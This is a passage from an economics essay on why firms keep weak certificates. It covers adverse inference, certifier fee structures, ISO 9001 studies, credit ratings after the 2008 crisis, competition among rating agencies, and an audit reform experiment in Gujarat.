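Suppose there is no rival, the empty certificate costs 10, and all five firms hold it. Each makes a net profit of 50. One firm gives up the certificate and truthfully announces that it is worthless.

Buyers can think of two explanations. The firm may have left on principle, in which case it is probably as good as the average firm and worth 60. Or it may be a 20 that wants to save the fee and has found a flattering excuse. If buyers give the first explanation a probability *p*, they will pay

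60*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 40*p*

The firm gains by leaving only if this is more than 50, so *p* must be above 75 percent. Buyers would have to expect more than three principled departures for every departure by a 20. The announcement doesn't help much by itself, since a 20 can make it too.

The lower the fee, the harder it is for a firm to give up the certificate. At a fee of 2, buyers would have to be more than 95 percent sure that the firm left on principle for leaving to pay off, but at a fee of 30, 25 percent would be enough. Firms that complain about a certificate for years may keep renewing it partly because the fee, though annoying, is small compared with what they could lose if buyers misread why they left.

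The firm's own quality does not appear in the calculation, so the firm at 100 has as much trouble leaving as the firm at 20, unless it can do something the firm at 20 could not successfully copy, such as paying for a tougher inspection or letting customers into the factory. A long public record might also help, as it could for Dr. Bronner's, the American soap maker that gave up its B Corp certificate over objections to the standard.

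### Beliefs and network effects

Dropping an empty certificate can hurt a firm even if it has no rivals, because the harm comes from what buyers believe. Leaving a network, by contrast, hurts a firm because others have stayed. Suppose a company is the only maker of a valve for dialysis machines and sells to one customer. No other valve maker holds the certificate, so the certificate gains no value from being common. If the company stops renewing it, the customer still wonders why, because the company could be better or worse than the customer can see.

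In a network, users generally lose less by leaving as more of the others leave. With adverse inference, which firms leave matters more than how many. Suppose two of the five firms have given up the certificate, and buyers know the average quality of those that left but not each firm's quality. If the firms at 20 and 40 left, the leavers average 30 and the stayers 80, so the certificate is now worth 50, more than when everyone held it. If the firms at 20 and 100 left, both groups average 60 and the certificate is worth nothing. A few excellent firms could make the certificate worthless by leaving, even if it would keep its value after many weak firms left.

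The remedies differ too. From a straw vote like the one that helped Farrell and Saloner's firms, the five suppliers would learn that they all dislike the certificate, but buyers would learn nothing about a supplier that later dropped it alone. If all five agreed to drop it on the same day, none would look worse than the others and each would save 10. A single firm can also drop it safely if it has another way to convince buyers of its quality, whereas a typist who learns Dvorak can't persuade an office to replace its keyboards by proving that she types well.

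Both effects can keep the same firm certified. The fittings maker's four largest customers may insist on ISO 9001 partly because they know its paperwork and partly because they suspect any supplier without the certificate. If thirty of her competitors dropped it, the paperwork would become less useful to her customers, but they might still have doubts about her if she dropped it too.

### How much certifiers choose to reveal

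Lizzeri's result depends on a monopoly certifier charging every firm the same fee. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, show that a certifier can earn just as much by revealing everything if its fee can depend on the result. In the five-firm example, it could publish each firm's exact quality and charge that quality minus 20. The fees would be 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, again totaling 200. With a flat fee, weak firms won't pay for an accurate result, so the certifier has to make the results less precise to keep them as customers.

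After the financial crisis of 2007–09, regulators proposed that rating agencies charge flat fees in advance, so that an agency would not earn more by giving a better grade. In Pollrich and Strausz's model, flat fees make certificates less informative. But the model assumes honest certifiers, so it leaves out the inflated grades that the reform was meant to prevent. Flat fees could still be worthwhile if inflated grades are a bigger problem than less informative certificates.

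In Celik and Strausz's model, a monopoly certifier has a reason to reveal more than Lizzeri's does. Buyers choose how much to buy, so better information helps them order the right amount, and the certifier can charge for that improvement. Each seller knows only how likely its product is to be high quality. In their main example, the certifier earns 1/4 if it sells an empty certificate at a single price. It earns 1/3 if it offers the same certificate at many prices and buyers can see which price each seller paid, because more confident sellers choose to pay more.

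The certifier in this example still does no testing. Giving every seller a perfect test would raise the total value of trade to 1/2, but a seller with almost no chance of a good result would pay almost nothing, so the certifier would earn nothing from serving them all. More generally, the certifier reveals everything sellers already know but gives at least some of them less than a perfect test. It is unclear how many real markets resemble this, since buyers probably rarely know what a supplier paid its auditor.

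Asseyer and Weksler assume instead that sellers learn their quality only by buying the test. A certifier then earns the most by offering a precise test at a fee that only some sellers pay. As in Dye's situation, buyers can't tell whether a seller who discloses no result failed the test or never took it. Credit ratings are finely graded, and American cities and states sell about half of their bonds without one. Energy Star, an American government label for efficient appliances, has only a few grades and covers 96 percent of the dishwasher market. Asseyer and Weksler conclude that a regulator may inform buyers better with a less precise test, because more sellers will take it. Wide coverage should also make buyers more suspicious of a missing label, so they probably have more doubts about a dishwasher without the label than about a bond without a rating.

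Even a certifier that cares only about informing the public may publish coarse results. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2014) gives an example in which firms' qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose applying costs a firm 0.4 on the same scale. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms above 0.8 apply, and buyers learn only that the rest are no higher than 0.8. If it publishes only whether a firm is above 0.5, the whole upper half applies. The average squared error in buyers' estimates of quality falls by about half, from 0.043 to 0.021.

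Harbaugh and Rasmusen compared this with real environmental labels in rich countries. Only 5 of 174 voluntary labels gave exact or finely graded results, while all 5 mandatory ones did. Five mandatory labels are a very small sample, and governments may prefer to require labels for things that are easy to measure. Still, the example is a reason not to assume that every pass-or-fail certificate is meaningless. Even if a firm is right that its certificate is crude, that doesn't necessarily mean the certifier is exploiting it.

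### Does ISO 9000 signal quality or improve it?

Firms certified to ISO 9001, part of the ISO 9000 family of quality standards, tend to do better than others. This could be because the standard improves them, because better firms seek it out, or because buyers reward the certificate itself. Only the last reason makes the certificate valuable to a firm that learns nothing from the audit.

*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (2005) followed every publicly traded American manufacturer that obtained the certificate between 1987 and 1997. Three years after certification, these firms were performing significantly better than comparison firms. This held for each of the several methods used to choose the comparison firms, though the size of the difference varied. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2008) matched adopters with similar non-adopters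 among nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, employment and average earnings grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, which is weak evidence of some real change inside the companies.

Matching can't fully rule out that firms seek certification when they already expect to grow. A before-and-after study reported in Quality Magazine found that certified companies had better sales and profits than others, but had been ahead by the same amount before they were certified. This suggests that stronger companies were more likely to seek certification, and that it didn't improve their results. The certificate could still be a good signal, because buyers would be right to think that certified companies were better.

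Ann Terlaak and Andrew King came closest to isolating the certificate's effect as a signal in *The effect of certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard* (2006). In an eleven-year panel of American manufacturing plants, they found that plants grew after certification and that operational improvements did not account for the growth. The effect was larger where buyers had more trouble learning about suppliers. This pattern fits the view that the certificate works as a signal, and would be hard to explain if it mainly made factories run better.

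Certification does not seem to signal quality in every sector. *A signalling framework for drivers of ISO 9000 certification* (Mangiarotti and Riillo, 2013) found that, among firms in Luxembourg, it signalled quality to foreign buyers in manufacturing but not in services.

All of these studies measure what a firm gains by getting a certificate, but adverse inference is about what it loses by giving one up, which can be very different. When all five firms in the example hold the empty certificate, none sells above the average price, but each would lose 40 by dropping it. For ISO 9001 the loss must often be small, since so many firms give up the certificate every year. The firms that keep it may be those with the most to lose, and an average across all firms would hide this.

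In China, the ISO 9001 certificate has apparently stopped working as a signal. *Faking ISO 9001 in China* (Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral, 2019) reports interviews with 40 quality managers, consultants and auditors between 2014 and 2016. Nearly 90 percent described lax audits, and about 70 percent said that auditors might renew a certificate without visiting the factory. One interviewee had been offered a certificate for about 6,000 euros. Several managers said that a supplier's certificate meant nothing to them, and companies audited certified suppliers as if they had no certificate. The researchers found some interviewees through others, so the percentages may not be typical of the country.

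China had close to 300,000 ISO 9001 certificates in force at the end of 2015, more than any other country. If buyers really ignore the certificate, they should think no worse of a supplier without it, and suppliers should have little reason to pay for one. The interviewees explained the high number by saying that government agencies regarded the certificate as a passport to international trade.

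## Why buyers, investors and regulators go on asking for it

The fittings maker could let her ISO 9001 certificate lapse if her customers stopped asking for it. The purchasing manager who asks for it at her largest customer thinks no better of it than she does, but his company's purchasing manual requires it. To change the manual, he would have to persuade the quality director and the lawyers, who would want to know what to ask for instead. If he waives the rule for her and her fittings burst, everyone will know that he made the exception. The company also likes to tell its own customers that all its suppliers hold the certificate.

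A supplier is legally free to give up the certificate, but the person who requires it may not feel able to stop asking for it. He is bound by a written rule, he has his own reputation to protect, and his company wants to look respectable. Any one of these alone could keep him asking.

### Rules and contracts that name the standard

A standard named in a rule stays there until someone amends the rule, whatever people come to think of the standard. Credit ratings are the best-documented example. Agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade bonds from AAA down to D, according to how likely they think the borrower is to pay. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are called investment grade, and the rest high yield or junk.

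A town's pension fund that wants its bond manager to avoid risky borrowers can require in the contract that 90 percent of the money be in investment-grade bonds. Either side, or a judge, could check that in a few minutes, whereas a contract for "safe bonds" would leave the two sides arguing about what that means after the first loss. ECGI's *The Private Use of Credit Ratings* reports that the asset manager BlackRock has defended ratings on these grounds, saying that naming them in investment guidelines makes clear to everyone how investors expect a manager to handle their money.

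The trustees may think the agencies' ratings are mediocre and still want this clause, because it sets a limit that the manager can't change. To replace it, they would have to find another measure, redraft the contract and persuade a manager who probably uses similar terms with all his clients. Meanwhile, companies that issue bonds keep paying for the ratings that contracts require, just as suppliers keep the certificate that buyers ask for.

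### Being wrong in company

A purchasing manager might go on asking for the certificate even if the manual didn't mention it. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein explained this kind of caution in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model, some managers are skilled and others are not, but nobody knows which, not even the managers. Skilled managers tend to notice the same evidence, so they make the same mistake when it is misleading, while unskilled managers' opinions are random. Employers therefore judge a manager both by whether she was right and by whether she agreed with the others.

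In a simple version, half of all managers are skilled. Skilled managers all see the same evidence, which is right 80 percent of the time, while unskilled ones might as well toss a coin. Two managers each decide whether a bond is safe. If employers believe that both used their own judgement, this is how likely they will think it that the first manager is skilled:

| | The other manager was right | The other manager was wrong |
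|---|---|---|
| **She was right** | 65% | 53% |
| **She was wrong** | 13% | 46% |

A manager looks worst when she is wrong and the other manager is right, because two skilled managers would never disagree. She even looks better when both are right than when only she is.

Now suppose the other manager chooses first and her own evidence points the opposite way. The two opinions cancel out, so each is equally likely to be correct. Employers will on average put her chance of being skilled at 56 percent if she copies him and 33 percent if she follows her own evidence. She therefore copies him, and nobody benefits from her evidence. Employers who understand this will learn nothing from her agreement, but that doesn't give her a reason to dissent.

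The result depends on skilled managers making the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, a wrong decision would lower the estimate to 29 percent whether or not the other manager was wrong too.

Relying on a shared standard protects buyers from blame when a supplier fails. If a certified supplier's fittings burst, the purchasing manager has made a mistake that any careful buyer could have made. The mistake would be his alone if he had approved an uncertified factory after visiting it, even if his visit was a better check than the audit. He can therefore have good reason to demand a certificate he considers useless, as long as other buyers demand it too.

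### Certificates for show

Organisations also want to look respectable. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that many official procedures exist because society expects a proper organisation to have them. These procedures bring in money and customers and discourage awkward questions, whether or not they improve the work. When the procedures interfere with the work, organisations tend to keep them on paper and carry on as before, which sociologists call decoupling.

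Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) why organisations in the same field grow alike. Some give in to governments or large customers they depend on. Others copy a successful competitor because they don't know what works, or hire professionals who all learned the same methods. A practice can spread in any of these ways without anyone finding out whether it works.

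For *Suppliers' Compliance with MNCs' Codes of Conduct* (2007), Niklas Egels-Zandén studied nine Chinese factories that made toys for Swedish retailers. The retailers had codes of conduct on workers' rights and used outside monitors to check that suppliers followed them. Egels-Zandén instead interviewed employees unofficially and unannounced. All nine factories broke some of the standards he studied, and more than two-thirds broke most of them. All nine had also deceived the monitors by keeping what the monitors saw separate from how the factory really ran.

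Nine factories are too few to represent a whole industry, and the study doesn't show how much the retailers wanted to know. If the factories fooled the retailers, the retailers should be willing to pay for better audits. If the retailers mainly wanted to tell shoppers that someone had checked, a better audit would cost them more and reveal problems they didn't want to hear about.

### What failed in 2008

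Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on each pool in layers. The top layer was paid first, so it would lose money only if a great many borrowers defaulted at once. Credit rating agencies thought this very unlikely and gave many top layers their highest grade, AAA. Then house prices fell across the United States, and borrowers did default together. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006.

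The worst failures were in structured securities like these, which repackage other loans. Ratings of corporate and municipal bonds seem to have reflected their risk reasonably well before and after the crisis, according to the ECGI article, which cites a 2017 study by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and John Hund.

Carrier Management (2013) reports that examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, found that one large rating agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own methods when determining ratings. The larger agencies still issued 96.5 percent of ratings in 2012, down from 98.8 percent in 2007.

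Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939A required every federal agency to review its regulations, "remove any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings", and choose another standard of creditworthiness. Crane Data quotes the SEC as saying in 2015 that it had removed ratings from 32 rules and forms.

Finding a standard to replace credit ratings was difficult, as SEC (2015) shows for money market funds, which hold short-term debt and which many savers treat almost like bank accounts. The old rule generally required 97 percent of a fund's holdings to have a rating in the top short-term category. In 2014 the SEC proposed requiring a fund's board to find instead that the borrower had an "exceptionally strong capacity" to repay. Many commenters thought this would cause confusion. Some also warned that without objective criteria, funds would buy riskier debt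 for the higher yield, and that different funds would judge the same risk differently. The final rule requires the board to consider a list of factors and find that a security presents "minimal credit risks". The SEC first proposed removing ratings from the rule in March 2011, and funds did not have to comply with the new version until October 2016. Any legislator who wants to require a check on bonds or AI models without naming who does it or how is likely to meet the same difficulty.

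### What happened when the law stopped asking

While a law requires funds to use ratings, we can't tell from a fund's use of them whether it wants them. If funds have other reasons to use ratings, they should keep using them after the law drops the requirement. Otherwise, use should collapse. Researchers can observe this without asking firms for their opinions, which the firms might misstate. Congress also chose the timing of the change, so it didn't depend on when any particular fund became dissatisfied with the rating agencies.

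Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2024), in *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets*, studied funds' investment mandates, the written statements of what a fund may buy. They used a program to find the relevant passages in each prospectus and search them for agency names, letter grades, and phrases such as "investment grade". The main American sample had 19,304 prospectuses from 2,642 bond funds between 2010 and 2020, and the European one had 12,382 documents from 2,189 Luxembourg-based funds between 2012 and 2021. The researchers checked 100 of the American passages by hand and found that the program had classified every ratings variable correctly in 97 of them.

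Money market funds were the ones that federal law had required to use ratings. In 2015, 18 percent of them mentioned "NRSROs", the official term for rating agencies registered with the SEC, and by 2018 only 1 percent did. The 2015 figure was low partly because many prospectuses cited the SEC's rule instead. The fall shows that funds rewrote their documents when the law changed, but their managers may well have kept reading ratings.

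Ordinary bond funds had been free to choose whether to use ratings, and Baghai and colleagues found that they used them more after the crisis. The share of American funds whose mandates referred to ratings rose from 90.0 percent in 2010 to 94.4 percent in 2020. In Europe it rose from 46.8 percent in 2012 to 65 percent in 2020. In a typical year, fewer than 0.5 percent of the American funds that used ratings stopped using them, while 8 percent of those that didn't use them started. About half of the American increase came from existing funds changing their mandates, and the rest from funds opening and closing.

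These totals count "investment grade" and "high yield" as references to ratings, though a fund could use either phrase loosely, without meaning a rating. On a stricter count, which requires mention of an agency, a letter grade or a similar term, American use was much lower but also rose, from 57 to 62 percent.

A longer series of American prospectuses, each covering a group of funds, goes back to 1999. The share that used ratings grew by about 0.5 percentage points a year before 2008 and 0.3 points a year afterwards. Growth may have slowed because some investors lost confidence, or because few groups were left to adopt ratings. References to S&P and Moody's dipped slightly for a time after 2009, while references to their smaller rival Fitch kept rising. But funds seem to have added Fitch to their mandates without removing the other two.

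Nobody in the bond market could have missed the criticism. The researchers also measured the tone of 4,241 articles about rating agencies in the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal, and found that it became much more negative after the crisis. If funds had kept using ratings only because each thought its own doubts were unusual, this coverage should have helped change their minds.

The test is therefore good evidence that private demand for ratings did not depend on the federal rules. It is weaker evidence about what the demand did depend on, because the rules changed nationwide, leaving no similar group of funds under the old rules for comparison, and because state laws still referred to ratings.

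### Where the law still names ratings

Section 939A binds federal agencies, but American insurers are regulated mainly by the states, which set common standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). An insurer has to hold capital against possible losses on its bonds, and it can generally hold less if they have a better rating.

Insurers have bought more and more bonds with private letter ratings, which an agency gives to the issuer or a few investors and does not publish. These ratings made up 42 percent of the securities filings that the NAIC reviewed in 2024, up from 25 percent in 2023 (Callahan 2025, *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows*). American life insurers bought nearly $30 billion of these bonds in a single quarter, or 9.7 percent of their bond purchases (S&P Global 2026).

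Outsiders can't see a private rating, so it does little to help them compare bonds. Much of its value to an insurer may come from how the regulator treats it. *Market Knows Best* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that life insurers used far more private ratings after regulators proposed a change in capital charges, with the largest increase among the insurers most affected. It also estimated that privately rated bonds carry extra risk worth about three notches, the distance between A and BBB. But much of that extra risk came from the bonds being hard to sell, and less from hidden default risk.

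Researchers at Columbia University were harsher, concluding that private ratings are more inflated and less accurate than public ones, according to Columbia Business School's *Inflated ‘Private’ Ratings Are Masking Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026). Institutional Investor reports that, by the researchers' count, life insurers' privately rated holdings grew from $46 billion to $481 billion, and from 1.5 to 12 percent of their bond portfolios. In *Private Credit*, KBRA, a rating agency with an obvious interest in the matter, questions the study's methods and how it interprets the evidence.

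The NAIC also had doubts some years earlier. The Royal Gazette reports that the NAIC compared its own staff's grades for 109 securities with the private ratings they later received, which were on average three notches higher. The NAIC retracted the study after insurers and others in the industry objected. Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* notes that the NAIC has had the power to challenge private ratings since January 2026. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that it moved in September to add further checks on ratings. So far the NAIC has responded to its doubts by policing the ratings that insurers bring it, but it still relies on them. Its own staff grade only a small number of assets, so it would need far more analysts to do without these ratings.

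Federal bank regulators still use the term "investment grade" but don't rely on rating agencies to assign it. Existing American capital rules define it by whether a borrower has adequate capacity to meet its commitments. Under a proposal summarised in Federal Reserve (2026), the capital a bank needs for a corporate loan would depend on the borrower's "assessed creditworthiness". Investment-grade loans would count at 65 percent of their value, instead of the 100 percent that the current standardised approach applies to all corporate loans. Regulators estimate that about 53 percent of the largest banks' corporate exposures would qualify, according to Mondaq. Unlike a town's pension trustees, banks have large credit departments that can make these assessments.

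### Are bond investors locked in?

Bond funds kept using credit ratings after the ratings' failures became notorious, which looks like lock-in but may have been reasonable. Ratings failed worst on structured securities, and bond funds mostly hold corporate bonds, municipal bonds and government debt. An investor could distrust the agencies' ratings of mortgage securities and still reasonably trust their ratings of an electricity company's bonds.

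Some differences between funds fit this explanation. Baghai and colleagues found that corporate bond funds were the most likely to use ratings, and that European funds used them most when investing in American debt, where the agencies have the longest record. Mortgage funds made up 10 percent of the American funds that never mentioned ratings but only 0.2 percent of those that did. That comparison may mislead, because many American mortgage securities have government backing and investors need ratings for them less.

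Accuracy can explain why so many funds used ratings, but it doesn't obviously explain why the number grew. Baghai and colleagues suggest that competition could explain the growth. A fund that wants to attract savers has to convince them that it won't gamble with their money, and a mandate that names ratings is a promise they can check. As more funds compete for the same savers, more of them have to make that promise.

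Funds would also keep using ratings if no alternative worked as well. Bond prices give some indication of risk, because a risky borrower usually has to offer a higher yield, but they can also fall in a general panic, and a mandate based on them would then force funds to sell when prices are low. Many bonds also trade too seldom to have a reliable price. The manager's own judgement cannot replace ratings either, because the mandate exists to limit it.

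Some investors manage without ratings. More than half of the corporate bonds issued in the Nordic countries in 2017 had none, and about a third of European funds didn't mention ratings in 2020. It is less clear whether a large American fund could do the same. Researchers compared a few American mandates that didn't mention ratings with others that did, and found them shorter and vaguer. Index funds, which have to follow a published list of bonds, made up 35 percent of the American funds that didn't mention ratings and 10 percent of the others. The list already limits the manager's choices, and its compilers may have used ratings to select the bonds.

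Blame avoidance is probably part of the reason. Younger funds were more likely to name ratings, perhaps because managers without a track record are the most afraid of being wrong alone. But the reason might also be that investors reasonably want tighter limits on a manager they don't know.

The desire to look respectable explains much less about bond funds than about the toy factories, because bond funds follow their mandates. Investment-grade funds had 96 percent of their corporate bond holdings in investment-grade bonds, compared with 7 percent for high-yield funds and 60 percent for funds that didn't mention ratings. Departing from a stated policy can be expensive. Investors in Schwab's YieldPlus fund sued over such a departure in 2008, and Schwab paid $119 million to settle.

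Baghai and colleagues accept that lock-in is possible. Ratings may be a convention that survives although better measures exist, and the market might work as well or better if every fund used prices. The growing use of ratings doesn't rule this out, because a network effect would also draw in more funds. The first condition for lock-in probably holds, because a fund that dropped ratings on its own would have to explain an unfamiliar mandate to every investor. It is doubtful that a feasible alternative exists. A prospectus can't show whether most investors would prefer that everyone switched. To find out, someone would have to ask them what they would pay for a joint switch to another measure, as Bursztyn and colleagues asked students about TikTok. On present evidence, the better explanation for the continued use of ratings is that they are good enough for ordinary bonds and nobody has found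 another measure that is as easy to write into a contract.

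## Why a weak certifier is not displaced by a better one

Barnett offers a theory of why an established certifier can do mediocre work for years and keep its clients, even when they could switch to a better one. The fittings maker, for example, has more choice than bond investors do, since many registrars audit against ISO 9001. If her registrar reads little but the manual, a rival that spends a day on the factory floor ought to win her business and please her customers.

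### How far the work can slip

The theory starts from the fact that users can see little of a certifier's work. A diner knows by the end of the meal whether a restaurant is any good, but an investor who reads audited accounts may learn only years later that the auditor missed a fraud. If no fraud comes to light, the investor still can't tell whether the auditor was careful or the company was honest. Users therefore judge a certifier largely by its record.

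A new certifier needs years to build a record. Until it has one, Barnett argues, it must charge little more than its costs, or even less than them, and it will do this only if it expects to charge more later. Its prospective clients also can't tell whether it is more careful than the certifier they already have.

Users also face switching costs, and neither side of the market can easily move alone. In Barnett's example, a company has little reason to send its payment records to a new credit-reporting agency if its trading partners look only at the established one, Dun & Bradstreet.

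Barnett concludes from these premises that a dominant certifier will reduce its effort until users are just short of leaving. Suppose a thorough factory audit takes five days, and the registrar saves €1,000 for each day it skips. If it skips one day, the supplier and her customers lose €400 a year from undetected faults. A second skipped day adds €1,200 to that annual loss, a third adds €2,000 and a fourth adds €2,800. A rival offers all five days for the same fee, but switching would cost them the equivalent of €4,000 a year. The registrar can skip three days, because they would then lose only €3,600 a year by staying. If it skipped four, they would lose €6,400 and would switch.

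Failures are also hard to attribute. If a certified fitting bursts, the auditor may have been lazy or the supplier may have hidden a bad batch. If users blame the registrar for only half of what its shortcuts cost them, they will count the €6,400 as €3,200, and the registrar can skip the fourth day too.

Skipping the first day is sensible because it saves €1,000 and costs only €400, but skipping the third saves €1,000 and costs €2,000. The registrar could instead do all five days and raise its fee. Barnett argues that it cuts days because clients can see a fee and fix it in a contract but can't easily specify or observe effort.

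Certification markets tend to have few firms and little turnover. Barnett found that, mergers aside, no firm had joined the small group that audits large American public companies in at least 50 years. Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, so users don't tolerate every failure, but no newcomer took its place. In 1988 American workplace-safety regulators began accrediting several testing laboratories to make it easier for others to compete with Underwriters Laboratories, which still dominated the market when Barnett wrote.

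This evidence fits the theory but doesn't test it, because a market can also have few firms if those firms are good or if large ones have lower costs. New certifiers do sometimes succeed. KBRA and another smaller rating agency, DBRS, have since taken a prominent share of the market for rating mortgage securities.

### A profit worth protecting

The same barriers that let a certifier check less carefully also give it a reason not to become too careless. Suppose a certifier earns €2 million a year more than it could in any other business, and expects this to last ten years. Its good name is worth €20 million, ignoring interest. If it nearly stopped checking, it would save €3 million but run a 30 percent risk of a scandal that ended the business, for an expected loss of €6 million, so it keeps checking. If new rivals competed away three quarters of the extra profit, its name would be worth only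 €5 million and the expected loss would fall to €1.5 million, which is less than it would save by cutting back.

Barnett calls this the certification paradox. It makes him wary of reforms that add competitors, and he is equally wary of harsher penalties. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act exposed rating agencies to liability as experts when a bond's offering documents quoted their ratings. Moody's and S&P responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for asset-backed securities, so new offerings stopped until the SEC waived the requirement.

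He finds more promise in how certifiers are owned. A nonprofit's managers can't share out the money they save by skipping days, and the law limits their pay to a reasonable amount. Most of the leading certifiers outside finance are nonprofits, including Underwriters Laboratories and several of the main societies that certify ships as seaworthy. American forestry companies sponsored their own label for sustainable timber. When it failed to win much trust, they turned it into a nonprofit that they govern jointly with academics and conservationists.

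The popularity of nonprofits suggests that users trust them more, but it is weak evidence that they check better. Barnett lists the Better Business Bureau, a nonprofit, among certifiers with alleged failings. His clearest figures are for American savings banks, which aren't certifiers. In the 1980s, savings banks owned by shareholders failed up to twice as often as mutual ones, which belong to their customers. Barnett also notes that investor-owned firms can raise capital more cheaply, and he leaves open whether governments should favour nonprofits.

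### Choosing one's own examiner

In the five-day example, the supplier and her customers both wanted a good audit. But when suppliers pay for their own audits, they choose the auditor, and a supplier with something to hide wants one who won't find it.

Rating agencies originally charged investors. They began charging bond issuers instead in the early 1970s, about when cheap photocopying let investors easily share ratings without paying. The auditee-pays model gave agencies a reason to keep producing ratings that readers could get free, but it also made their income depend on the companies they graded.

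A firm can exploit differences between auditors even if none of them is corrupt. Suppose a factory falls slightly below the standard, and each honest auditor has a 20 percent chance of passing it by mistake. If the factory can try five auditors and show buyers only the best result, its chance of passing rises to 67 percent. If some auditors are known to be lenient, the factory can save time by going to them first, and strict auditors then lose business.

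Vehicle emissions tests provide some evidence of this. Barnett cites a study of more than 4.5 million tests at 3,257 firms, which found that firms with more competitors nearby passed more polluting vehicles. A driver whose car fails can easily try another garage, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in the choice.

### When Fitch became a serious rival

For decades Moody's and S&P dominated corporate bond ratings. Then Fitch expanded through mergers, and its share of ratings in the median industry grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the fact that Fitch's share grew much faster in some industries than in others. In real estate, for example, its average share rose from 17 percent in 1995–2000 to 42 percent in 2001–06, while in air, water and road transport it rose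 only from 12 to 15 percent.

If competition improves quality, Moody's and S&P should have done better work where Fitch gained most. Becker and Milbourn found the opposite by three measures:

| Measure | Result where Fitch's share was higher |
|---|---|
| Level of ratings | About one firm in five rated a notch higher, for a 14-point rise in Fitch's share |
| Link between ratings and bond yields | About a third weaker, comparing industries at the 75th and 25th percentiles of Fitch's share |
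| Default within three years, junk-rated firms against investment-grade firms | 2.2 times as likely, against 7.7 times where Fitch's share was low |

The default figures matter most, but they come from one version of the analysis and cover only S&P's ratings. The first result also weakened when Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time. The estimate fell to about one firm in nine and was only marginally significant.

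Becker and Milbourn think these results arose because competition reduced the future profits that had given Moody's and S&P a reason to protect their reputations, much as in Barnett's paradox. Shopping probably doesn't explain the results. The two agencies rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't suppress a bad rating by going to Fitch.

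Fitch might also have grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising anyway. Becker and Milbourn found almost no relation between Fitch's market share and an industry's borrowing or profits, but they could not rule out every hidden difference. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved features of industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. This casts doubt on the claim that competition inflated ratings. It is less clearly a problem for the result on defaults, since ratings can become less accurate without rising on average.

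The effect of competition may depend on the rival. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government debt ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS did. It also found signs that regulatory pressure weakened the temptation to win business with generous ratings.

This is compatible with Lizzeri's result that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything they learn, because Lizzeri assumes that certifiers measure quality perfectly and keep to the rules they announce. In his model, certifiers therefore compete only over how much to reveal. Rating agencies also decide how much work to do and how far to please the client, and investors can't observe either.

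A better test can fail to attract even the firms that would benefit most from it if buyers are unsure whether to trust it. In the example of the five firms with the empty certificate, each firm netted 50, and the best one left for a rival's accurate test at a fee of 5. Now suppose buyers have never heard of the rival. They will pay 100 for a firm with a score of 100 if they are sure the test is genuine, but only 20 if they are sure the firm bought a flattering score. The best firm then gains by switching only if buyers are more than 44 percent sure that the test is genuine. The firm worth 80 needs them to be more than 58 percent sure.

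Competition should work better where users pay for the checking and soon find out whether it was right. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that competition had good effects among stock analysts. Investors pay these analysts indirectly and can check their short-term forecasts, whereas companies pay for bond ratings that may take ten or twenty years to prove right or wrong. They also cite a study of insurance ratings, which became more informative because S&P entered a market with only one established agency. Adding a second certifier may therefore help even if adding a third does harm.

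### Honest audits in Gujarat

If the problem is who chooses and pays the auditor, a government could change that without changing the standard. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. Regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price,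 many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings. Industry had gone to court to abolish the requirement and lost.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. Half of the plants, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
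2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, typically within about ten days. Auditors knew this could happen but not where.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Duflo and colleagues also arranged back-checks at a sample of the plants under the old system to compare auditors' reports with actual emissions. Auditors reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and that 73 percent were just under it, at 75 to 100 percent of the permitted level. The back-checks found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent over the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who invents a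 reading just under the limit saves the cost of measuring, whether the plant is dirty or clean.

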